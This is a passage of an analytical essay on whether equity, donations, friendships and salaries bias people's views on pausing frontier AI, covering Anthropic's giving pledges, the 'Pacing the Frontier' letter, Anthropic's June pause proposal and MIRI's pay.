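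Nonprofits differ in whose money they accept. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the labs. Transformer disclosed in the same article that its main funder is Coefficient, so reporters who cover these ties may also have them.

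### What the Anthropic pledges are worth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to company listing documents cited by Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. If they sell none before giving, the pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares, whose value depends on the share price.

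| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| October, at the last private price | about $59 | $79 billion |
| November 18, at the offering price | $83 | $112 billion |
| December 3, at the close | $121.04 | $164 billion |

In March, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion. It relied on an estimate that each of the seven founders owned 1.8% of the company, or 12.6% in total. The listing documents imply that the founders own about 10% on a fully diluted basis. At that share, the pledges would have been worth about $30 billion in March.

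The founders may never give this money away. The filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes, and leaves the timing and recipients open. Still, a nonprofit that expects even a small part of the money has reason to care about the share price. A 10% fall from the December 3 close would reduce the value of the pledges by about $16 billion, roughly twice what Coefficient has directed to date.

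Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of equity, and about half the staff take part. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges. Canelakes cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the company's match would add another $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $102 billion on December 3, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If that baseline is the offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition, worth about $42 billion, would become possible at about $124.50 a share, less than 3% above the December 3 close.

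People who give their shares away no longer profit from them, but because of the match, these gifts may not remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a long-serving researcher owns 100,000 shares, keeps half and pledges half. With the match, charities will receive 200,000 shares. A 10% fall from the December 3 close would cost her about $600,000 and her chosen charities about $2.4 million. If she cares about those charities as much as about her own wealth, pledging has made her more anxious about the share price.

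### The altruistic stake

Someone who expects a lab's wealth to fund causes she cares about has an altruistic stake in the lab's success, even if she owns no shares. This stake can create a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, because a secondary interest doesn't have to be selfish. A researcher who hopes that Anthropic's founders will pay for malaria nets has a reason to want the company to grow, and that hope could distort her judgement about a pause, just as the hope of personal gain could.

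The Anthropic employee who defended his equity in the discussion of Carlsmith's new job argued that his colleagues' donations already gave him, by his estimate, 99% of his altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

The arithmetic supports his claim. At $95 a share, the estimated employee pledges and matches equal about 800 million shares. If he were the researcher with 200,000 shares going to charity, those shares would be 1% of his altruistic stake if other people gave 19.8 million shares to his favourite causes. That is about a fortieth of the employee pool, which excludes anything from the founders. This is a modest assumption, since many of Anthropic's staff have ties to effective altruism.

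His argument doesn't cover the shares that an employee keeps, though. The researcher's other 50,000 shares were worth about $6 million on December 3, and colleagues' donations would not replace that money if she wanted to stop working or buy a home. He expected to give away most of the equity he hadn't already pledged, so the argument fits him better than it fits a colleague who plans to keep everything. It also depends on people caring equally about a gift whoever makes it, but many donors enjoy choosing the recipient and being thanked.

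With those limits, the argument is sound, and it weakens the case against employees who give most of their equity away. Refusing the shares would remove only a small part of such an employee's reason to want the company to do well. But almost all of the rest of that reason applies equally to a nonprofit researcher, a grantmaker or a student who cares about the same causes. One participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism feared that people in the movement would go easy on Anthropic, be harsher on OpenAI, and shape their policy proposals to suit Anthropic. He thought outsiders could fairly demand proof that the movement's proposals were free of this influence, and that such proof would be hard to give.

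An altruist who compared the number of lives at stake would rarely oppose a pause to protect donations. Suppose that a coordinated pause cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, which would reduce the founders' pledges by about $33 billion. If a tenth of that money would have gone to charities that save a life for every $5,000, they would save about 650,000 fewer lives. But if the pause also lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 10,000, it would save more than 800,000 lives in expectation. The donations would therefore matter much less than the pause's effect on the danger, unless that effect was tiny or the pause made things worse. As with an ordinary employee's shares, the more likely problem is that people hope pausing is a bad idea, and they may be slower to suspect that hope of biasing them when its motive is generous.

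### Karnofsky's marriage and his post on pausing

Holden Karnofsky told Rob Wiblin that the main question about stopping was what it would accomplish. He has some of the closest ties of anyone in this dispute. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. In 2023, while still at Open Philanthropy, he published a post about whether he favoured a pause, and opened it by disclosing his marriage and the financial interest he had in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

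He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once. Regulation would stop all general improvement of AI beyond the current best systems, and production of the most useful chips, until people knew how to go further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought this might take decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or a similarly bad outcome, at more than 10% if developers built advanced AI soon.

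He was less sure about campaigning for a pause, because he expected a campaign to produce something weaker. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips, which would make progress extremely fast once the ban ended. He preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which dangers would make it pause, because people who disagreed about the risk could all support them.

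His support for an ideal pause risked little, since no such pause was likely. His view of a policy that Congress could have passed is more telling. He said that a US moratorium on training runs larger than the existing ones would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement. He added that he had very little confidence in this view. The moratorium could have badly hurt Anthropic, then a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

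Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the company published in February 2026. Transformer quotes him arguing for measures that help companies reduce risk but "don't slow them down". Calvin complains that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it revised the policy. In 2023, Karnofsky had valued such policies largely because they might get companies and governments to agree on when to pause.

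His wife's stake has meanwhile become very large. Each founder holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and those shares were worth $29 billion on December 3. After giving away 80%, she would have almost $6 billion left. A critic can point out that Karnofsky's practical position moved toward his family's interest. But he was already sceptical of partial pauses in 2023, and someone with no ties to Anthropic could have given up on unilateral commitments after watching its rivals race ahead. His disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful with his judgement, but they can't determine from it how far the marriage has affected that judgement.

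### Friendship as a conflict of interest

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. A critic of Open Philanthropy applied this argument to AI safety and was troubled that senior grantmakers and senior Anthropic staff were friends. Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky while advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

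Friendships are worth taking seriously as a conflict of interest, partly because a researcher can't give up her friends as easily as she can sell her shares. She also gets much of her information from them. If she hears an Anthropic colleague explain a hard decision in private and reads the objections in an angry post, she will probably understand the company's side better. Supporting a pause might also feel like telling her friends that their work is dangerous.

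Friends can also be potential donors. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A reviewer who owned no shares could meet a narrow reading of that rule and still be judging the work of friends whose donations she hoped to receive.

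Friendship can also push people away from the labs' position. Many safety researchers have friends on both sides, and a campaigner whose friends all support a pause is under pressure to support one too. Friendship didn't keep everyone quiet, since several of Anthropic's old allies denounced it in 2026. A friend may also know something useful about whether a lab's leaders keep their word. Caplan's claim is plausible, but nobody has measured whether friendship or money has more influence in this dispute.

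### Why pause groups struggle to get grants

Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused the grantmaker Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If she is right, Coefficient's ties affect which opinions the public hears, even if every researcher it funds is unbiased. A nonprofit that needs grants might also avoid endorsing a pause for fear of losing them.

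Her charge has some support from people who know the field. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, critics said it was reluctant to fund anyone who tried to stop the labs. One of them thought a grantee could criticise OpenAI freely but took a slight risk by saying that Anthropic was harmful or should stop.

The same critic, however, mostly blamed a fear of controversy. He believed that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass Moskovitz or strain his political relationships. He listed projects it would no longer fund, including rationality workshops, summer camps for gifted students and research on enhancing human intelligence. A wish to protect Anthropic wouldn't explain those refusals, but a fear of controversy would explain both them and the refusal to fund protesters. Another critic complained that the grantmaker had obstructed inexperienced people who wanted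 to warn policymakers about AI, and guessed that it would defend this by calling them the wrong messengers.

Coefficient's public response has been more general and doesn't answer Elmore's criticism. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Berger has since said that he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role as new money arrives. The best evidence against Elmore's account of the motive comes from Moskovitz, who said when Anthropic went public that it and every other frontier lab "should slow down and stop racing". That would be a surprising statement if his grantmaker existed to serve the company. New donors may not correct Coefficient's blind spot on pause advocacy, since Transformer expects little of the money from Anthropic's shares to reach groups like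 PauseAI.

### Jaan Tallinn, an investor who wants a slowdown

People who own part of an AI lab do not always oppose a pause. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype, was one of Anthropic's first investors, in 2021, but he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the letter. His published grant priorities include speed limits on AI and a global off-switch.

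In a 2025 discussion, Tallinn described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known founders would have raised the money without him, that he could give more if he were richer, and that the world needed his donations more if AI advanced quickly. He conceded that critics had a fair point in asking what would happen if everyone in his position reasoned this way. The fund that distributes about half of his giving increased its payouts from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, although he found it hard to turn shares in private companies into cash.

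His last argument helps explain how he can own the shares and still support a slowdown. Suppose safety work needs $2 billion during a race and $200 million during a pause, while his shares are worth $1 billion in a race and half that in a pause. The shares would cover half of the work during a race and more than all of it during a pause. So a pause would shrink his fortune when he needed it less. A donor who wants to buy malaria nets isn't protected in this way, because a pause would cut her budget and leave just as many people at risk of malaria. The effect of an altruistic stake can therefore depend on the cause.

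Tallinn was also rich before he invested, and he had worried about AI for years, so he may be unusually hard to influence. His example shows that shareholders don't always oppose a pause, but owning shares may still have a weaker effect on him or on other people. One critic told him that his funding priorities put too little pressure on the labs, and that investing in a company can make it socially harder to speak out against it later. Tallinn agreed that he had hesitated to invest in Anthropic because doing so would look like approval. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in the company, partly because he didn't want the shares to bias what he thought and said about it.

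## Lab employees who ask for a slowdown

Many lab employees have a far larger share of their wealth in a single company than Tallinn does, and more than 1,100 of them also asked for restraint by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on July 28, 2026. If lab pay simply turned people against any limit on AI, very few of them would probably have signed.

### What the letter asks for

The letter's only request is that the US government back international work on the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The rest of the letter gives two reasons. The labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

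The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. It doesn't say what should trigger a slowdown, how long one should last or who would enforce it, and it never mentions extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He said they want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

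The letter's signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Joe Carlsmith also signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language.

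A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names from the first day. The count reached 1,224 the next day and 1,273 on July 30, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). By August 2 it was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). About six in seven of those people had signed on the first day.

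Mowshowitz also quotes early signing rates that Andrew Trask worked out on July 28.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These rates are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, and took employee counts from LinkedIn, which include salespeople and recruiters. The Google headcount seems to cover only DeepMind, but the letter groups all Google signers together, including a security officer at Google Cloud. Nobody has published a rate for safety researchers alone.

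The companies' signing rates are in the reverse order of what a simple theory about pay would predict. Anthropic's staff signed the letter at about five times the rate of Google's, even though their equity depends most on frontier AI. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, so a researcher there might have found it more awkward not to sign than to sign.

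On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24%, were anonymous. Some may have feared their managers, though that is less plausible at a company that endorsed the letter. Others may have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse. Anonymous signers gave up most of the credit a signature can earn among colleagues, so a wish to look responsible is a weaker explanation for their support than for that of named signers.

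### Whether the signers gave anything up

The letter is good evidence against the crude version of the accusation, that lab pay makes people oppose every kind of restraint. Amodei and his co-founders own billions of dollars of Anthropic stock and still asked the government to help build ways to slow their company down.

A critic can make the subtler argument that lab employees support only restraint that requires no sacrifice from them now. The letter fits this argument well because it stops no training run, and the tools it asks for may never exist. Even if they do, someone still has to decide to use them.

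Some signers' own explanations fit it too. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A shareholder could easily accept that. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented on the letter that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

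Nate Soares, who later asked whether being paid billions changes "the moral equation", criticised the letter clause by clause. It opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares thought this was a strange way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He called "pace" a weasel word and proposed saying that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. He was still glad that the letter existed.

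Mowshowitz agreed that the signers should have been able to say what Soares proposed, but thought the letter would have lost a lot of signatures if it had used the word "stop". If he is right, readers can infer little about any particular signer's views from the mild wording. A letter with 1,300 signers has to be acceptable to the most cautious of them, and this one was also signed by people who would have signed something much stronger.

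A few of these employees can be identified because 70 of the first-day signers left public comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Their colleague David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

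Gao had held this position since at least 2025, when he said in an online discussion that he had been loud and explicit about it many times. He thought it was really bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone, and he wished the world could coordinate not to. An Anthropic employee who worked on making its models more capable went further in the same discussion, saying that a global moratorium lasting decades would be much better than the present course. He said that he regularly expressed such views inside the company and that doing so hadn't hurt him much.

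Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that Gao's statement was weaker than a call for a ban, since someone who thought a ban could never work might also wish that the world would coordinate. Nanda did not want to campaign for a ban himself because he thought it had no political prospects and there were more useful things to ask for. He also expected speaking out to either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the lab. He would have been shocked if even 50 lab employees had publicly begged the world to shut down every AI company, including their own.

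Less than a year later, Nanda was one of more than 1,000 people to sign the pacing letter. He said having the option to slow down is obviously good. Like Hanna, he has an argument against a ban that doesn't depend on shares. But he also gave a reason for caution that somewhat resembles Joan's, although he feared losing influence, not equity, and said so publicly.

Some signers made a clearer sacrifice after the letter. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Coxon left Anthropic that week. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade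 above 10% (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). But Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

The subtler accusation fits the letter well and may fit many of its signers, but it doesn't fit Gao, Carroll or Clyde. They asked for more than the letter did, under their own names, while OpenAI was paying them. The list of signers doesn't show how many others agree with them.

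### Anthropic's June proposal and the listing

Other critics suspect the opposite, that the labs ask for restraint because they profit from it. This became a common charge on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, and co-founder Jack Clark. Holden Karnofsky was among those who gave them feedback.

Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. They warned that AI might become able to build its own successors sooner than most institutions are prepared for, and argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. They said Anthropic would help build systems that let each developer check whether the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause too if these systems existed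 and the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged in the essay that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. They said a credible pause would also need rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. One lab could pause by itself immediately, but they thought this would achieve much less, because it would change who was in front without creating the wider discussion they wanted.

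Anthropic had filed confidential papers for its listing only the week before, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. It had also recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI lab. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the same timing. Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal* (2026) collected several explanations of what the company stood to gain:

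- Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric, "perfectly timed for the IPO". He said that Anthropic would never actually want a pause.
- Francesco Bianchi, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, said the risk might be real but that it was very convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo.
- Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, thought that the labs wanted to frighten governments into banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which threaten the labs' profits.
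- The investor Jen Zhu Scott said that Anthropic needed a pause because it was running out of computing power and energy.

These people agree that Anthropic was serving itself, but disagree about what it wanted. In Marcus's account, Anthropic gains from talking about a pause but would lose from having one, while in Bianchi's it would gain from the pause itself. Evidence for one account of Anthropic's motive is therefore evidence against the other.

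The timing is only weak evidence for the suspicion, because almost six months passed between the confidential filing and the first day of trading, and a critic could have connected any safety announcement in that period to the listing. OpenAI published a similar call within days. Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing to go public, so a critic could suspect it of the same motive, but the two rivals might also have seen the same danger.

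The conditions that Anthropic attached give Marcus a better argument. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every state and company would have a strong incentive to break a moratorium, and that nobody could enforce one against a powerful government. If so, Anthropic will probably never have to act on its promise to pause when everyone else verifiably does. In February, the company had dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". Within four months, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have forced it to stop and offered one that depends on its rivals. Kaplan's argument could justify both decisions, but they also suited Anthropic's interests when it was about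 to sell shares.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it was not calling for a pause, only for systems that would make one possible. This answers the people who thought it wanted to freeze the market at once, but not Marcus, who had complained that the company didn't want a pause.

Garicano is alleging a form of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to hurt its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the same accusation earlier, and Anthropic rejects it. But Anthropic did not join Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others in July when they urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never advocated banning them and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

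Amodei denies wanting a ban, but he also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, as Willison noted. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, which lets a competitor catch up cheaply. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's profits and also keep dangerous abilities away from developers Anthropic considers careless. Amodei's denial is a good answer to the claim about a ban, but not to the broader suspicion that his safety policies happen to protect Anthropic's lead.

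A company's lobbying may be more informative than its essays, because a lobbyist has to take a position on an actual bill. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. According to Axios, OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Those safeguards may be an improvement, but unlike an outside audit, they leave the company in control of its own rules.

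The labs also have an innocent reason to ask the government for help. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors may be breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves to stop developing a product. A lab that sincerely wanted a coordinated pause might therefore need the government's help to get one legally.

### When a pause would help a market leader

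Some critics say that lab employees who own shares oppose a pause because it would cost them money, while others say that they support one because it would make them money. Both groups could be right, but about different kinds of pause.

In a simple model, the leading lab is worth roughly its share of the profits the whole industry will earn over the coming years, minus what it spends on training. The figures in this table are invented and in billions of dollars.

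| What happens | Industry profits | Leader's share | Leader's training costs | Leader's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5,000 | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| The leader pauses alone | 5,000 | 12% | 100 | 500 |
| All labs stop where they are | 2,500 | 36% | 100 | 800 |
| All labs stop, but only after catching up with the leader | 2,500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |
| All labs stop where they are, and open-weight rivals are banned | 2,500 | 50% | 100 | 1,150 |

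If the leading lab paused alone, its value would halve. If every lab paused, its value would fall by only a fifth, because cheaper training and a larger market share would make up for part of the lost growth. If the rules let other labs catch up before pausing, the leader would lose more than if it paused alone. If the rules also removed its cheapest competitors, its value would rise by 15%.

A researcher with $10 million of the leader's stock would therefore lose $6 million if rivals caught up first, but gain $1.5 million if the pause came with a ban on open-weight rivals. A researcher at the second-place lab might want something different. Suppose that lab has 10% of the market and spends $400 billion on training, which makes it worth $100 billion without a pause. A pause that let it catch up would raise its share to 20% and its value to $400 billion.

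The model assumes that racing ahead doesn't end in a disaster that makes all the shares worthless, and it may exaggerate the cost of pausing alone. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026) argues that a pause might not hurt Anthropic's listing, because the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for every legal purpose seems to have helped its business more than it hurt. OpenAI's pause in training lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), which is too short to show what a long pause would cost.

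The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the situation has become so dangerous that it is rational for a lab to stop even if no other lab does, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the next one. If every rival followed immediately, the leader in the table would be worth $800 billion, compared with $500 billion if nobody followed. Its shareholders would still lose money, but much less.

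The same shares therefore give a researcher a reason to oppose some pauses and support others. A critic who blames her shares whether she opposes or supports a pause hasn't explained her position, because his explanation would fit any position she took. To support his accusation, he has to specify the kind of pause and whether it would raise or lower the share price, then check whether her position matches her financial interest.

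Anthropic's proposal partly supports the critic on this check. Favaro and Clark warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and the leader in the table would also want to prevent that. But someone who cared only about safety would give the same warning. The two motives would favor different responses to a pause that let a more cautious rival draw level, because it would cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal without creating the danger that Favaro and Clark describe. Anthropic's view of that kind of pause would therefore be much better evidence of its motives.

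### What share prices could show

Share prices can show whether a slowdown would help or hurt a lab's shareholders, without relying on an invented table. Investors bet on this whenever they trade after news about a slowdown, and Anthropic's listing made those bets visible. Economists measure how news affects a share price with an event study. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, subtract that expected movement from its actual movement on the day of the news, and attribute the remainder to the news.

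Suppose that Anthropic's shares usually move by 1.5% when the market moves by 1%. One morning a Senate committee unexpectedly approves a bill for a coordinated pause. The market falls by 1% that day and Anthropic falls by 6.5%. The market accounts for 1.5 points of the fall, which leaves 5% for the bill. If the vote raised the chance of a pause from 5% to 15%, investors apparently think that a certain pause would cut Anthropic's value by about half:

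5% ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 50%

A rise in Anthropic's value would suggest that investors agree with Bianchi and expect the pause to protect Anthropic's lead. Comparing companies would help separate the two effects in the table. Chipmakers sell to all the labs, so a coordinated pause would hurt them whichever lab was ahead. If chipmakers' shares fell 10% on the news and Anthropic's value fell 2%, investors would seem to expect a smaller industry in which Anthropic has a larger share. News that Anthropic was pausing alone should instead lower its value and raise its rivals'.

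One day's trading would rarely be enough to estimate how a pause would affect the share price. Anthropic's shares fell by 9% on their second day, so a 5% movement could easily have another cause. If the unexplained part of a normal day's movement is about 4%, an average over 16 similar events would still have a typical error of about one percentage point. The researcher would also have to guess how much each piece of news changed the chance of a pause. A wrong guess could double or halve the estimated effect, but it wouldn't reverse its direction.

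The June proposal can't serve as a test, even though technology shares fell around that time, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet and too much else was happening. Hunter (2026), in *Market snapshot*, mentioned Anthropic's call for a slowdown but blamed the move out of technology shares on Broadcom, a chip company whose shares fell by more than 12% after it disappointed investors. Ma (2026), in *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath*, wrote that the next day's fall followed fears that interest rates would rise and that the boom in AI chips was fading.

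In the same proposal, Anthropic also asked for a way to slow down and announced that Claude was writing most of its code, two pieces of news that could move a share price in opposite directions. If its shares had been trading and had risen, investors might have ignored the request and bought because of the coding news. That would fit Marcus's charge that the company profits from talking about a pause. A vote in Congress or a court ruling would be a better test, since it could change the chance of a pause without revealing anything new about the models.

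Even a clear result would only show what investors expect, while a researcher's hopes depend on what she expects herself. If she believes that a coordinated pause would ruin Anthropic, she has the same reason to hope that pausing is a bad idea whether or not she is right about Anthropic.

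## The argument that pause advocates have motives of their own

People who have spent years warning about AI have reasons to hope that the public goes on believing them. Their opponents use this to turn the accusation against lab staff around:

1. A pause advocate's salary, donations, standing and identity depend on people believing that AI is very dangerous.
2. Stakes like these distort people's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous.
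3. The evidence on the danger, and on whether to pause, is ambiguous.
4. So advocates' support for a pause is partly a product of their stakes, and deserves the same suspicion as lab researchers' opposition.

Anyone who used the premises about judgement and ambiguity against lab staff has to accept them here too. They can still dispute the premise about advocates' stakes, or the conclusion that both groups deserve the same suspicion. A small stake may distort judgement without deserving as much suspicion as a large one. Selection is a problem for this argument as well, because people who already fear AI are the most likely to apply to a group that warns about it.

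### The exchange about the institute's salaries

The most detailed public argument about advocates' pay concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In September 2025 its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder and chair, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied that the book offers parables instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that exist before superintelligence. The three had founded Mechanize, a start-up that helps labs train AI agents.

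When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader accused its authors of motivated reasoning, since they stood to make a fortune from AI. A third objected that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. This critic argued that if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low, their donors would probably leave and they would lose their jobs. The critic thought MIRI's incentive might be stronger, because engineers who make AI more capable could move to safety work, while Yudkowsky and Soares had no skills that anyone else would pay for. But the critic didn't believe that money explained either side's views, and made the argument to show how easy such accusations are to make.

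Several readers disputed the claim about skills. Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could probably return to that work after a few weeks of study. A former MIRI intern wrote that a researcher at OpenAI preparing for dangerous AI abilities had a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. That would be more than Yudkowsky earned and at least three times what Soares earned. The former intern also expected donors to keep paying Yudkowsky if he decided that extinction was unlikely and worked on a finer problem of aligning AI with human values.

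Yudkowsky's own prospects were harder to settle. The critic thought he couldn't do an entry-level job in modern AI research, while others pointed to his value as a writer. One reader claimed that a lab would gain billions of dollars from his and Soares's endorsement, because talented people who had stayed away on their advice would agree to work there. Another offered to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for it, and estimated its value to Meta at $440 million. He assumed that it would make a tenth of the staff at Meta's superintelligence lab 10% more productive for ten years, on an annual payroll of $4.4 billion:

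0.10 × 0.10 × 10 × $4.4 billion = $440 million

Even that estimate is probably far too high. Most people who build frontier AI have already rejected Yudkowsky's arguments, and his endorsement would lose much of its value if they knew Meta had paid for it. But 1% of the estimate is still more than seven years of his salary, so if a lab would pay him that much to change his mind, he has a financial reason to do so.

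Other readers found the comparison with lab pay out of touch. A salary that looks modest beside OpenAI's is very high for a charity, and almost nobody earns as much for advocacy on malaria or factory farming. Both sides therefore have a financial reason to think that AI is enormously important, as a danger or as a product. This is a good point, but it can't explain why one side wants a pause and the other doesn't.

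### What the tax filings show

The critic was almost exactly right about the salaries. US charities have to publish what they pay their officers, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures from MIRI's filings.

| Year | Contributions to MIRI | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5.8 million | $125,000 | $70,000 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $166,490 | $129,916 |
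| 2022 | $1.6 million | $188,233 | $166,575 |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $599,970 | $236,614 |

The timing gives the critic some support. MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, then turned to what MIRI (2025) calls raising the alarm, and Yudkowsky's pay tripled the following year. But donors weren't rewarding the alarm at that point. In 2024 their contributions didn't cover his salary, and MIRI was spending gifts from 2020 and 2021, when it was still mostly a research group. Contributions fell partly because MIRI, by its own account, had enough money to go six years without a fundraiser.

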